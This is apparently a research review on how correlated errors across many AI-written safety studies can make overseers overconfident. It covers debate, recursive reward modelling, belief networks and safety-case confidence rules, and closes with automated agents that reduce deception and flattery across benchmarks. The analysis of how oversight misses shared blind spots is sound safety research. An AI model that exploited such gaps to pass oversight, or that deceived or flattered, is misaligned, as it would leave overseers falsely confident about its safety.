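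This example is contrived, but Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a more natural version. They consider reviewers who each miss 10% of faults, with a correlation of about 0.44 between any two reviewers' misses, a figure they derived from the finding that nine judges were worth roughly two independent ones. The correlation could arise because every reviewer is certain to miss some faults, or because faults vary in difficulty. In either case, two reviewers both miss a fault 4.94% of the time. All nine reviewers miss it 4.64% of the time in the first case and 0.94% in the second, so adding reviewers barely helps in the first case but keeps helping in the second. An overseer can't tell from data on pairs which case applies.

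Ghanem and Al-Bander conclude that measuring the shared blind spot takes groups of at least three studies. Groups of three may still be too small. If someone tosses nine coins and sets a tenth so that the number of heads is even, any nine of the ten are independent, but all ten together are not. Ten studies form 1,013 groups of two or more. To test any of these groups, researchers also need many cases in which they know whether each study was wrong, and they have almost no such cases for the safety of a new kind of model.

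### Why debate and reward modelling do not solve this

Bowkis and colleagues think existing oversight schemes fall short partly because they assume that one person can judge each piece correctly. Experts disagree about some pieces, such as how far the results of an experiment on a small model apply to a large one. Ought's judges disagreed widely even about single steps in arguments over film reviews. Splitting the work still helps if each piece is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often that is true of safety research.

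The harder problem is combining the results. Debate usually splits a claim into sub-claims that together imply it, but the ten papers together don't imply that the model is safe. Each paper supports a probability, and the overall probability depends on how the papers' errors are related, which isn't a property of any single paper. An auditor who samples papers won't find the problem, because every paper is correct. Recursive reward modelling, in which people use AI assistants to help them evaluate a more capable system, has a similar limitation. Even if the assistants evaluate all ten papers well, the person still has to decide how strongly ten favourable verdicts together support the claim that the model is safe.

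Debaters could list the shared theory as a separate sub-claim, like the missing conditions in the Lisbon example, but only if someone notices it. Prover-estimator debate goes a little further, because one debater must also estimate how likely the sub-claims are to be true or false together. But the person who judges the debate at the end judges only one claim, and it is unclear how well that judgment would test an estimate about ten claims.

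### Belief networks in safety cases

People who certify aircraft and nuclear plants have faced a similar problem for decades. They write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. Bowkis and colleagues suggest borrowing a tool from these fields, the Bayesian belief network. It is a diagram with a node for each uncertain fact, arrows showing which facts depend directly on which others, and a table of probabilities for each node.

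For the ten tests, the network has 12 nodes: whether the model is dangerous, whether the shared assumption holds, and the ten results. Arrows run from the first two nodes to each result. The network needs 42 numbers, compared with 4,095 for a table of every combination. Once someone has filled in the 42 numbers, a program can calculate the 1.1%.

The weakness is that the network includes a shared assumption only if someone adds a node for it. Without that node, the same program will report a risk of 1 in 1.5 million and give no warning that anything is missing. A network therefore accounts for the correlations people know about, but Bowkis and colleagues worry most about the unknown ones.

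Their source for the idea is also more cautious than they are. In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) suggest belief networks for the narrower case of several dependent pieces of evidence under a single claim. Even there, they recommend trying a range of values to see what changes, and do not advocate assigning firm probabilities. The table of remaining risks above tries a range of values in this way. It doesn't establish which row is right, but it shows that an overseer should spend the next month on the shared assumption and not on an eleventh test.

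Attempts to calculate confidence in a whole safety case have a poor record. According to Rushby (2017), two NASA researchers, Graydon and Holloway, examined 12 proposed methods, some based on belief networks. They got implausible results from all 12 by slightly changing the inventors' examples.

Simple rules that guard against correlation can be too pessimistic. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) discusses two ways to calculate confidence in a claim that needs all its subclaims to be true. One multiplies the confidence in each subclaim, which is right if they are independent. The other adds up the doubts, which is safe however the subclaims are correlated. With ten subclaims at 95% each, the first gives 60% confidence and the second guarantees only 50%. With twenty, the figures are 36% and zero. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*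 (2025) reports the same difficulty with an argument that an AI system posed no unacceptable risk of cyberattacks, where calculated confidence could fall toward zero.

Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend either rule for general use. In their new method, they first examine why a claim has several subclaims. If testing and code analysis are different ways of looking for the same faults, the second should raise confidence, but multiplying the two confidence values would lower it. They calculate a number only after checking the argument's logic and searching for reasons it might fail. That search seems more likely than the calculation to reveal a shared assumption.

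### Proposals and replies

Bowkis and colleagues propose several lines of research. One is to have an agent condense a large body of work into a few new studies that people can check closely. A second agent would try to predict the original papers' conclusions from the condensed version, which would be scored on how accurate those predictions are. This would leave fewer results to combine, but it wouldn't remove an error the original papers share. If they all depend on a false theory, a condensed version that repeats the theory will let the second agent predict their conclusions very well.

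They also suggest testing whether agents can forecast sets of correlated events, and trying new oversight schemes on questions that experts can answer but the overseers can't. In another exercise, one team would hide errors in a collection of papers for a second team to find. Because the answers are known, these tests could show which methods cope with correlation. Hossain and colleagues found that the best way to combine votes depended on whether most judges shared an error or only a small group did, which suggests that such tests are worth running. They recommend using a small set of trusted examples to choose the voting method. But a method that works on past questions could still miss a link that first appears with a more capable model.

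Discounting each AI-written paper doesn't correct for correlated errors across papers. Some readers thought that Bowkis and colleagues had focused on the wrong problem. One commenter expected people to know that AI-written research is unreliable and to discount it, so that millions of papers would count for only as much as thousands of human ones. In that case, the main harm would be wasted effort rather than false confidence. But in the ten-test example, an overseer who assumed that each test misses a dangerous model 60% of the time instead of 30%, and still treated the tests as independent, would estimate the risk at 0.07%, one-sixteenth of the true figure.

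Another commenter had built prototypes of an interface that lists the assumptions and resources that studies share. For instance, if three projects use one dataset, a fault in it undermines all three. This approach takes little effort and addresses the problem directly, at least for links that someone can record, but the commenter had not yet made a version of the interface they found useful. For links that nobody has recorded, Ghanem and Al-Bander propose that an auditor who can't find out what two systems have in common should not count them as independent.

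A different response is to automate only the research that a benchmark can score. Chen, Wen and Kirchner take this approach in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, citing Bowkis and colleagues' warning as a reason. Their agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, looked for training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and flattery. For each kind, the agents worked on three to five benchmarks at once, and the combined score fell to zero if any benchmark failed to improve. The top method for every behaviour also improved results on another benchmark that the agents never saw. When the agents worked on only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over.

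Varied tests and a hidden one protect well against a method that works only on its benchmark. But people chose the benchmarks, and the experiment did not test whether those benchmarks all leave out the same danger. It also did not measure how likely a model is to be safe if it does well on all of them.
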